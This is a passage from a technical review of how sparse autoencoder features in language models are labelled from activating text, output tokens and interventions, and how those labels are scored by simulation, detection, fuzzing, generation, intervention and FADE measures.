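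Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't report how often steering fails. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are concerning for safety-critical uses.

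## Where the three methods agree and where they disagree

Token lists, activating passages and interventions sometimes all support the same label. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model is an unusually well-documented example.

### The Arabic-script feature

Arabic script has its own blocks of Unicode characters, so a program can recognise it without a human or a language model to judge. Bricken and colleagues scored each piece of text $s$ by how much more probable it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole,

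$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

and compared the scores with the feature's activations. They then looked at the feature's output tokens and intervened on it.

| Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Specificity | Arabic script's 81% share of the feature's active tokens is an average. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. |
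| Specificity and sensitivity together | The correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score is 0.74 over 40 million tokens. |
| Output tokens | Most of the vocabulary scores close to zero. A small separate group with high scores consists of Arabic characters and pieces of them. |
| Ablation | In a short Arabic passage, the model predicts every token in Arabic script less well and the full stop better. |
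| Steering | Fixing the feature at its highest observed activation after the numbers 1 to 10 changes the continuation in line with the label. |

Arabic is about 620 times as common among the tokens that activate the feature as in the training text. The ablation evidence is less precise, because Bricken and colleagues show ablation's effect on individual tokens but give no average.

Even here, the feature activates on different tokens from the ones it promotes. The tokeniser splits many Arabic characters in two. The letter ث, for example, becomes one token for the byte D8 and another for the byte AB. The feature typically activates only on the last token of such a character, and the tokens it promotes most include D8, which can start the next character because many Arabic characters begin with it. The label "Arabic script" covers both input and output, but a label that named particular tokens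 would have to differ between them.

Agreement was also easier to get here than in most models. Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so a feature that recognises the script is also useful for predicting it. The SAE decomposes the model's last layer, so no later layer could counteract the feature's effect. Bricken and colleagues also say that they cherry-picked this feature and the others they studied in detail, because a simple program could recognise the relevant text.

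The feature is probably not an accident of one training run. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random seed, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. That second feature's output tokens and ablation effects also fitted the label.

### Testing labels from passages against labels from tokens

For deeper models, the most direct comparison comes from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They sampled 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and labelled each in three ways:

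- **MaxAct** gives the explainer passages that activate the feature, mostly the strongest ones.
- **VocabProj** gives it the 50 tokens with the highest logit-lens scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- **TokenChange** gives it the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most when the feature is clamped at a high value.

TokenChange averages the change in each token's logit over all positions in 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each. Because the model runs in full, the result includes the response of later layers, which VocabProj leaves out. But most random prompts would not activate the feature naturally, so TokenChange measures the general effect of amplification and could miss an effect that occurs only in the feature's usual contexts.

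Each label then faced two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro saw only the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The label passed if

$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}}$$

where the two sides are the averages over the two groups of sentences.

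In the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while being steered with the feature at each of four strengths. It did the same with two other randomly chosen features, at strengths that changed its next-token distribution by similar amounts. GPT-4o mini was given the label and the three sets of twelve texts and had to choose the set that matched the label, so random guessing would be right one time in three.

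For the residual-stream features of Gemma-2-2B, VocabProj labels passed the output test in 56.5% of cases, TokenChange labels in 54.9% and MaxAct labels in 49.2%. The 95% confidence intervals are about two points either side, so both output methods beat MaxAct but are hard to tell apart. These percentages look better than they are because some correct answers are guesses. Suppose that the judge always chooses correctly when a label is informative about the output, and guesses otherwise. If $q$ is the share of informative labels, then

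$$\text{score} = q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-q)$$

which gives about 35% for VocabProj, 32% for TokenChange and 24% for MaxAct. Judges aren't that simple, but the calculation suggests that most labels from any single method said little about what the feature does to generated text.

The order reversed on the input test, where MaxAct labels passed in about 57% of cases and labels based on the two token lists together passed in 53.1%. This test has no simple chance rate, because ten sentences generated from an unrelated label would often leave a sparse feature inactive, and then both averages are zero and the label fails.

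The gap of 3.5 points is small considering that the token-based labels use no activating text. Gemma 2 may favour these labels because its embedding and unembedding share one matrix. On neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MaxAct led by much more on the input test, scoring 85.6% against 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. That comparison changes both the model and the kind of unit, so it doesn't show that the shared matrix explains the smaller gap in Gemma 2.

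Combining the evidence worked better than any single method for SAE features. When the explainer saw activating passages together with either token list, its labels passed the input test in about 67% of cases in Gemma's residual stream, ten percentage points more than with passages alone. This gain seems surprisingly large for evidence about outputs, and part of it may come from longer labels. A more detailed label gives Gemini more words to use in its sentences, and one strongly activating word is enough to raise a sentence's score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this as one reason why combining the raw evidence did better on the input test than joining two or three finished labels. Joining the finished labels did best on the output test. Asking a language model to merge them into one description did worse on both tests.

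The results also depend on the SAE's position in the model. The best combined labels scored about 66% on the output test for residual-stream features but only 45% to 50% for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer with because individual MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. VocabProj did better on the output test in later layers, as one would expect of a method that skips every layer after the feature's own.

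### When two labels describe one feature

Average scores don't show whether two labels for the same feature conflict, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, which the researchers call composition. For another 23%, the VocabProj label expressed a broader concept than the MaxAct label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

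The clearest example of composition is a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. The labels "business competition" and "war" are compatible because the first describes the text that activates the feature and the second describes the words it promotes. Together they suggest that the feature helps predict phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". From the combined label, but from neither label alone, we can predict that ablating the feature should make "war" less likely in a report about a takeover, while a report about a battle may not activate the feature at all.

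Other joint labels are less convincing. For feature 5635 of a layer 19 MLP dictionary, the passages suggested references to political events and milestones, while the tokens suggested days, weeks and months. The feature may predict a date after an election is mentioned, but one can invent a link between almost any two labels, so this one needs its own test. The joint label has support if ablating the feature makes "week" and "month" less likely specifically in political passages. If the effect is the same wherever the feature is active, the politics may be incidental.

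The same problem can arise when the promoted token is an ordinary function word. For example, a feature might activate in passages about health statistics and promote "among". An explainer given only the passages would label it "health statistics", although the feature might respond to any phrase that "among" is likely to follow, such as "the disease is most common". Health writing would supply many of the strongest examples because it often compares groups of people. Testing the feature on passages about another topic, such as music that is popular among teenagers, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

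Sometimes the difference may come from poor labels rather than from the feature. In the example of unrelated labels, feature 1450 in layer 19, the label based on passages was "notable locations, organizations, or events", while the one based on tokens was about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. Both are so broad that it's unclear whether they conflict on anything specific.

The percentages cover only descriptions that passed both the input and the output test. For Gemma's residual stream, MaxAct labels scored about 57% on the input test and 49% on the output test. If the two tests were independent, only about 28% of MaxAct labels would pass both. The filter also favours agreement, because a passage-based label that describes the output well enough to pass is more likely to resemble a label based on output tokens. Across a whole dictionary, the share of similar labels is therefore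 probably below 41%, and the share of unrelated ones above 13%.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) are less optimistic about the overlap between input and output evidence. They scored features separately for capturing patterns in the input and for having an understandable effect on the output, and found that features rarely score high on both. Steering worked two to three times better once they discarded features with low output scores. Their finding is compatible with the more optimistic one, since a filter that requires success on both input and output can select the minority of features whose input and output evidence agree.

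### Dead features

A feature that never activates in the corpus has no passages to label it from. Researchers call it dead, although the corpus may lack the right text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were dead. They tried to "revive" 1,850 features that had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia, using prompts built from the features' output tokens.

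Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate each feature with 1,600 prompts. Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the VocabProj and TokenChange labels, and a program built 1,450 random combinations of the tokens behind those labels, including tokens the feature suppresses as well as ones it promotes. A feature counted as revived if any prompt activated it. This happened for 491 residual-stream features, which they report as 62%, and for 85 MLP features, or 9.1%.

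Of these 576 features, 423 activated on a two-token prompt made up of the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence and a token from the feature's lists. Gemini's sentences activated 70. The high revival rate therefore depends largely on very unusual text, and there are at least three explanations for it.

The feature may respond to the listed token itself, which happened to be rare in the corpus. In that case, the token should also activate the feature in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Or the feature may respond to almost any token that directly follows the beginning-of-sequence token and so has no earlier text as context. Many unrelated tokens would then activate it equally well. Or the feature may respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at the beginning-of-sequence token is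 the same whatever comes next, and every listed token would appear to revive the feature.

There is some evidence that features of this last kind exist. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied extremely large values that many models produce in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions. In Llama, these values occur mainly at the beginning-of-sequence token, and they found 62 SAE features that activated almost exclusively there. A corpus search that leaves out this position would find no examples for such features. This explanation would also fit the much higher revival rate in the residual stream, because early MLP layers write these values and the stream carries them through later layers.

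This evidence is indirect, however. The 62 features come from Delisle and Tan's own SAE for Llama, and the effects of massive activations were weaker in the Gemma 2 models they studied. If Gemini's sentences also started with the beginning-of-sequence token, a feature that responds to that token should have activated on all of them, so such a response is a poor explanation for most of the 423 cases. A response to whatever token comes next seems more plausible. Repeating the two-token prompts with tokens from other features' lists, and recording the position where each feature activates, would distinguish the explanations. If unrelated tokens revived just as many features, the revivals would be weak evidence of what the features normally respond to.

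Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that many revived features had easily interpreted token lists and labels that passed the output test. This is evidence of what such a feature does when amplified, but it can't show that the feature plays any part in ordinary text, where it may never be active.

### Dense features and misleading ablations

A dense feature is active on a large share of tokens, so the passages that activate it resemble the corpus as a whole. The Llama Scope feature labelled as references to climate change is dense, so most of the text that activates it must be about something else.

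The token list can be misleading too. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that Gemma Scope contains pairs of dense features with opposite decoder directions. If $d_j = -d_i$, then in Gemma

$$s_{j,w} = -s_{i,w}$$

for every token $w$, so the tokens at the top of one feature's list are at the bottom of the other's. An SAE may need such pairs because its activations can't be negative. To represent a quantity that rises above and falls below some typical level, it can use one feature for each direction. Two separate topic labels would hide this, whereas a description of the pair could say what the quantity is and when it is high or low.

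A large ablation effect doesn't necessarily mean that a feature carries something important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

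Massive activations explain this. They can make nearly all the variation in a layer's activations lie along one direction, and an SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. Let $u$ be this direction and $v$ a direction perpendicular to it, and suppose that the activation is $2u$. An SAE could represent it with two features whose decoder rows are $u+v$ and $u-v$, each with an activation of 1:

$$(u+v) + (u-v) = 2u$$

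The two $v$ terms cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves $u-v$, so the activation loses half of its $u$ component and gains a $-v$ component it did not have before. An SAE trained with another seed might use a different direction in place of $v$, which would give its features different decoder rows.

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top features that lie outside the dominant direction. The average loss rose 88% to 100% as much as it did when they removed the whole features, so most of the damage seems to come from breaking the cancellation. A label based on the passages that activate such a feature would neither explain the large effect of removing it nor be supported by that effect.

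How often features recur in another run depends on both the model and the SAE. Delisle and Tan's main experiments used TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features but don't penalise the size of their activations. Adding a strong enough penalty on activation size raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Without the penalty, 87% recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B.

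### Features that a truth probe reads

Passages and ablation can also support different labels for features connected with a property such as truthfulness. Researchers often detect such properties with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, whereas a corpus probe is used to label an SAE feature. A linear probe that recognises true statements may give a lot of weight to a feature's direction, but that may not be enough to justify labelling the feature "truth".

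*Decodability is Not Causality* tested whether such features affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model factual statements and instructed it to judge them incorrectly. They ranked the features of a layer 20 SAE in two ways. The first ranking used the alignment between a truth probe's weight vector $w$ and each decoder row,

$$c_i = d_i \cdot w$$

ignoring the sign. The other used the gradient to estimate how sensitive the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" is to each feature. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but it means that most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

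The researchers then ablated features that appeared in both top lists, an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe, and random features. Ablating 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating the probe-only features changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

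The label "truth" isn't quite accurate even for the shared features. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and it didn't make the answers more accurate. This supports the claim that the features raise "True" relative to "False" under these instructions, which is narrower than the claim that they represent whether a statement is true.

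The contrast between features the probe reads and features that drive the model's answers is less sharp than it appears from these figures. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the same answers they later measured. On statements not used to rank the features, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones. The alignment score also doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature adds $z_i c_i$ to the probe's reading, so a well-aligned but inactive feature adds nothing.

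The researchers also selected 16 features by combining alignment with activation. Ablating these changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times the figure for the 16 best-aligned features and more than the figure for the 16 shared ones, even though the selection did not use the model's answers. Some of the disagreement therefore came from reading the probe's weights without checking which features were active. The experiment covers one task and one layer of one model, so the remaining gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

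### Choosing the wording of a label

A label's wording can show which kinds of evidence support it. In the table, A stands for a kind of text and B for a group of output tokens.

| Activating text | Output tokens | Ablation or steering | Wording that the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly A | Also belong to A | Ablation makes those tokens less likely in A | "Activates on A and promotes its continuation", as for Arabic script |
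| Mostly A | A different coherent group, B | Ablation makes B less likely in A | "Promotes B in A", as the business and war feature might |
| Mostly A | Coherent group B | No test yet | "Activates on A; its decoder row favours B" |
| Mostly A | No coherent group | Ablation changes where the next layer attends | "Activates on A and affects attention" |
| Mostly A | Any | Ablation has little effect | "Activates on A", with no claim about the output |
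| Mostly A | Coherent group B | Ablation makes B more likely | "Activates on A and lowers B in the prompts tested" |
| Mostly A | Any | Suppression fits the label but amplification does not, as with "AI self-disclaimer" | "Activates on A; suppression reduces the behaviour", with the strengths tested |
| None in the corpus | Coherent group B | Amplification makes B more likely | "Promotes B when amplified; usual input unknown" |
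| Nearly all text | Mirror image of another feature's list | Any | No topic label; give the density and name the paired feature |

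## How a proposed label is scored

A label's score measures how well the label predicts the feature's behaviour. The judge sees the label without the evidence behind it and makes a prediction, which researchers compare with what the feature actually does. In most scoring methods, the judge predicts when the feature activates, which tests the input claim. A few methods test the output claim.

### Simulation

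Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron, then used the label to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers later applied the same method to SAE features. They usually ran it only on passages that activate the feature, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and two colleagues, final version 2025).

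This choice of passages favours broad labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the label "stop" got a high simulation score for a feature that activates only at the end of phrases like "don't stop". Suppose the test has ten 20-token passages, each with one "don't stop", and the feature is equally active every time. A judge using the label "stop" marks the right token in every passage, and the correlation is 1. If five of the passages were about bus stops, the judge would mark five tokens wrongly and the correlation would fall to 0.70.

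These papers use the label to predict whether the feature is active, which is the reverse of a corpus probe. A label's recall is the share of activating text that fits the label, and its precision is the share of text fitting the label that activates the feature. The label "Stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because all the activating text fits it but much of the text that fits it does not activate the feature.

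### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge reads the label and five short passages in random order, and answers 1 for each passage where it predicts the feature will activate and 0 for the others. It doesn't have to find the token responsible. In the main experiments of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, each feature had 100 activating passages, spread evenly over its range of activations, and 100 on which it was inactive. The score is the judge's accuracy, so guessing gives about 0.5.

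Fuzzing uses passages with some tokens marked. The marks are on the tokens where the feature is active in correct examples, and on other tokens in incorrect ones. The judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In an early version, EleutherAI used five correct examples for every two incorrect ones, so a judge that accepted everything would have been 71% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, would give that judge 50%. This mattered because the judge mostly failed to reject the incorrect examples, even though their marks were on randomly chosen tokens.

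A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. The explainer's label for a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised marked words such as "is" as linking verbs. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs occur in most passages and the label therefore does little to help the judge decide which passages activate the feature.

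### Surprisal and embedding scoring

The other two activation-based scores don't need a yes-or-no answer from the judge. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probable a passage becomes when the label precedes it. For a passage $x$ and a label $z$, the gain is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns and $z_0$ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should produce larger gains on activating passages than on others. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger gain than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Statisticians call this quantity the AUROC.

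Embedding scoring works like a search engine. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them replaces the gain in the same calculation. The model used had 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

### How much the scores cost and how far they agree

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares the five scores on 800 labels for Gemma-2-9B features. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for every score except embedding scoring. The correlations are rank correlations.

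| Score | Estimated cost | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | About $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which the providers of the best closed models don't supply. Predicting one token at a time doesn't need those probabilities, but it costs $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even the cheap tests cost much more than writing the labels, which the researchers estimate costs about $200 per million features.

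Fuzzing probably agrees best with simulation because both depend on identifying the right tokens, but fuzzing is easier. A label for web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge could reject an incorrect example because the marked text wasn't a web address, whereas in simulation it had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature.

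The human ratings cover only 81 labels and provide little evidence about precision. The raters chose among four options, ranging from a label unrelated to the passage to one that describes the activation of its tokens, but no option was for a label that is too broad.

The median label for a Gemma-2-9B SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51 on both, and labels for the model's most active neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59. The labels therefore help predict when features activate, though with a typical label the judge is still wrong in about a quarter of cases. An SAE with random weights scored only 0.55 and 0.54, although *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes random baselines that stay competitive with trained SAEs.

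A low score can come from a bad label, a weak judge, or a feature that has no short description. Replacing Llama 70B with an 8-billion-parameter judge lowered the median fuzzing score for the same labels from 0.76 to 0.70. Because label-based scores mix these causes, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that they are a poor measure of how interpretable the features are. The paper adapts existing methods to work without labels.

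### Why high accuracy can go with very low precision

Detection and fuzzing tests have a much higher proportion of activating examples than ordinary text does. For example, if a judge using a label accepts 90% of the tokens that activate a feature and rejects 95% of those that don't, its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each is $(90 + 95)/2 = 92.5\%$.

Now suppose that the feature activates on one token in 10,000, and apply the same judge to a million tokens of ordinary text:

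| | Tokens | Accepted by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activate the feature | 100 | 90 |
| Do not activate it | 999,900 | 49,995 |

The judge accepts 50,085 tokens, and the feature is active on 90 of them. If the tokens that the judge accepts are the ones that fit the label, only about 0.18% of fitting tokens activate the feature. In general, with $p$ for the share of tokens that activate the feature, $r$ for the share of those that the judge accepts and $f$ for the share of the others that it accepts,

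$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

An activation rate of one in 10,000 is realistic. In the 131,000-feature SAE, an average of 30% of the features in each layer activated on at most one token in 50,000 (200 times in ten million tokens). Detection uses whole passages, which improves the figures somewhat. A passage of 32 tokens has at most a 0.32% chance of activating the invented feature, and the precision would be about 5%.

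Balanced accuracy barely rises even when precision improves greatly. To reach 50% precision on single tokens, the judge could accept only about 0.009% of the inactive ones. That would raise precision almost 280-fold, but balanced accuracy only from 92.5% to about 95%. A hundred inactive examples are also far too few to measure such small error rates. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of inactive examples has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 100, yet its precision on ordinary text would be below 1%.

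Some of the 5% may be the judge's mistakes, in which case the label is better than the calculation indicates. Still, if someone uses the label and this judge to find text that activates the feature, nearly all the text they find won't activate it.

### New text and harder counterexamples

Generation scoring tests precision more directly. A language model writes passages from the label, and researchers count how many activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test is a version of this method. EleutherAI tested 300 labels for GPT-2 features, with ten passages per label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages did not activate the feature.

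Both misleading Neuronpedia labels that *SAEExplainer* discusses failed this kind of test. Text based on either label did not activate the corresponding feature, whereas text based on the corrected label for the Dart feature activated it strongly. *SAGE* (2025) makes such tests part of labelling, with an agent that proposes several labels, tests them against the SAE and revises them.

Generation scoring doesn't measure recall. All ten passages written from the label "don't stop" could activate the feature, even though the feature also activates on "can't stop", which the label leaves out. A label that is too broad can also pass if the generator happens to write only the kind of example that activates the feature.

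Another way to catch broad labels is to use harder inactive passages in the detection test. Random passages are a weak test of a label like "stop", just as they are a weak contrast for an explainer. If the inactive passages were all about bus stops, and the judge in the invented example accepted 60% of them, balanced accuracy would be 65% instead of 92.5%. The lower figure shows that the label is too broad, though it doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary text either, because bus stops are rare there.

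EleutherAI tried taking such passages from a feature's neighbours, meaning features with similar decoder rows. But neighbouring features can be active on the same text, so a passage taken from a neighbour may not be a counterexample. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) looked for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and found that these refuted labels more effectively. They conclude that existing labels tend to be too broad and often overlook that a feature can have several meanings. They report better labels after giving them separate components and having the explainer refine them by exploring a tree of alternatives.

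Close counterexamples matter most for ambitious labels. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They inserted selected tokens into other text and had a language model search for counterexamples. Suppose a feature responds only to a phrase such as "let me check". It would look like a reasoning feature in any corpus where the phrase appears mainly in worked solutions, but it would also activate if the phrase were inserted into a recipe. In the later version of the paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they conclude that SAEs can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning.

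### Scoring a claim about the output

None of the tests so far involves changing the feature. In intervention scoring, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced, the judge works from text that the model wrote while researchers steered it:

1. The researchers take passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it does.
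2. An explainer sees ten of these prompts, together with the tokens that become most probable when the feature is amplified. It writes a short label, such as "numbers".
3. The model continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
4. The judge reads each continuation and the start of a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The researchers record how probable the judge finds the label as the next words.

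The score is the average increase in the label's log-probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

If the judge gives "numbers" a probability of 2% after the steered text and 0.5% after the ordinary text, that pair contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. A strong enough intervention would make any feature easy to describe, so the researchers compare features at the same intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention shifts the model's next-token distribution on average.

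In layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a random SAE, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled among the features. Scores were small in early layers and higher in later ones. One feature in layer 32 had a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple description of its input, but amplifying it made the model write words related to reputation.

Each feature had two labels, one based on the passages that activate it and one based on its effects on the output. The researchers scored the first with the fuzzing test and the second with the intervention test. Across the layer's features, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. On average, the features that were hardest to label from their activating text had somewhat clearer effects on the output. This supports labelling activating text and output effects separately, but it doesn't imply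 that a label which passes one test tends to fail the other, because the researchers used each test on a different label.

### Four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each label on both claims and report four numbers:

- **Clarity** measures whether text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than random natural text.
- **Responsiveness** measures whether natural passages that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't.
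- **Purity** measures whether the feature's strong activations are confined to the concept, which is the specificity of the input claim.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether steering with the feature makes the model write about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both come from comparing every passage in one group with every passage in the other. If $P$ is the share of pairs in which the passage expressing the concept has the higher activation, the score is $|2P - 1|$. A clarity of 0.57 corresponds to that passage having the higher activation in about 78% of pairs. Purity is the average precision over all possible cut-offs for counting the feature as active.

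Faithfulness compares the best steering strength with an ablated feature:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength. If steering raises the share from 10% to 25%, the score is 0.17.

Scoring a label on four separate measures helps to locate its fault. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt", which is too broad. Clarity was low because text about ordinary belts doesn't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were still high because the natural passages that activate it do contain the word.

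Puri and colleagues tested a thousand randomly chosen features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini was the judge.

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Keywords from activating text | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Logit-lens tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
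| Their own labels from activating passages | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Logit-lens labels did best on faithfulness and worst on clarity. This matches Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that input evidence best predicts what activates a feature, while output evidence best predicts the feature's effect on the output. Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve the explainer's prompt, which gives their own labels an advantage in this comparison. Small differences in faithfulness are unreliable, since the same Neuronpedia labels score 0.17 in another of their comparisons. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, the clarity of Neuronpedia labels fell to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts more finely, which makes an exact description harder to write.

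They also checked whether labels with high simulation scores do well on other measures, using neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. The explainer that wrote the labels had been trained on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores, which may have led it to produce labels without regard to purity.

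FADE's faithfulness score can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept, and it doesn't check that the steered text is coherent. The label "belt" would score well at a steering strength that makes the model repeat "belt" endlessly.

### When the judge and the explainer share a model family

A judge from the same model family as the explainer may share its blind spots. Puri and colleagues suggest that a language model might mention a concept's language only when it isn't English. If a feature responds only to English apologies, the explainer might label it "apologies", and a judge with the same habit would test the label with English apologies. The label would pass even though Spanish apologies don't activate the feature. Two related models might also understand a vague label such as "formal tone" the same way, while a human reader would understand it differently.

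In detection and fuzzing, the judge's predictions are checked against recorded activations, so the judge can't raise a score merely by approving of the label. Scores are less protected from this when the judge rates the label itself. *SAEVerbalizer* instructs the judge to be conservative about vague words such as "things" and "terms", and to give unrelated lists a low rating. But the judge sees only activating examples, so if a feature labelled "stop" didn't activate on "bus stop", the judge would have no example showing that the label was too broad.

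There is some evidence on family bias in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, where the researchers varied the explainer and the judge. These are median scores:

| Explainer | Judge | Fuzzing | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Human | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
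| Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The Llama judge did not noticeably favour Llama's labels over Claude's or a human's, and Llama's labels scored about as well when Claude was the judge. So a large bias towards labels from the judge's own model family seems unlikely in these two tests. However, the table has no scores for Claude judging its own labels, and similar medians don't rule out shared errors on particular features.

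FADE's results leave more room for a judge's bias toward its own labels. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its own labels scored 0.58 on clarity and Llama-3.3-70B's scored 0.54, while the two were level on responsiveness and purity. The clarity test has the judge write text from the label, so GPT-4o mini's labels could score higher because the same model uses words the same way in both roles. But GPT-4o mini may also have written more precise labels, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without a second judge.

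Puri and colleagues also compared other judges' ratings of passages with those of GPT-4o. If models from one developer shared most of their errors, GPT-4o mini should have agreed with GPT-4o more often than Llama-3.3-70B did. On passages where GPT-4o found no trace of the concept, GPT-4o mini agreed 93.4% of the time and Llama 88.7%. On passages where GPT-4o found the concept clearly expressed, Llama agreed more often, 92.6% of the time compared with 79.3% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini seems to have been the stricter judge, which complicates the comparison, and there were no human ratings to show which model was right when they disagreed.

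## Why a high-scoring label can still be wrong or ambiguous

A high detection or fuzzing score shows that a judge can use the label to predict when the feature activates. People often also infer that the feature affects the output as its label suggests, that the model learned the concept, that the label identifies only this feature, or that a retrained SAE would contain the same feature. Any of these inferences can be wrong even when the score is high.

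### Good predictions without the expected effect

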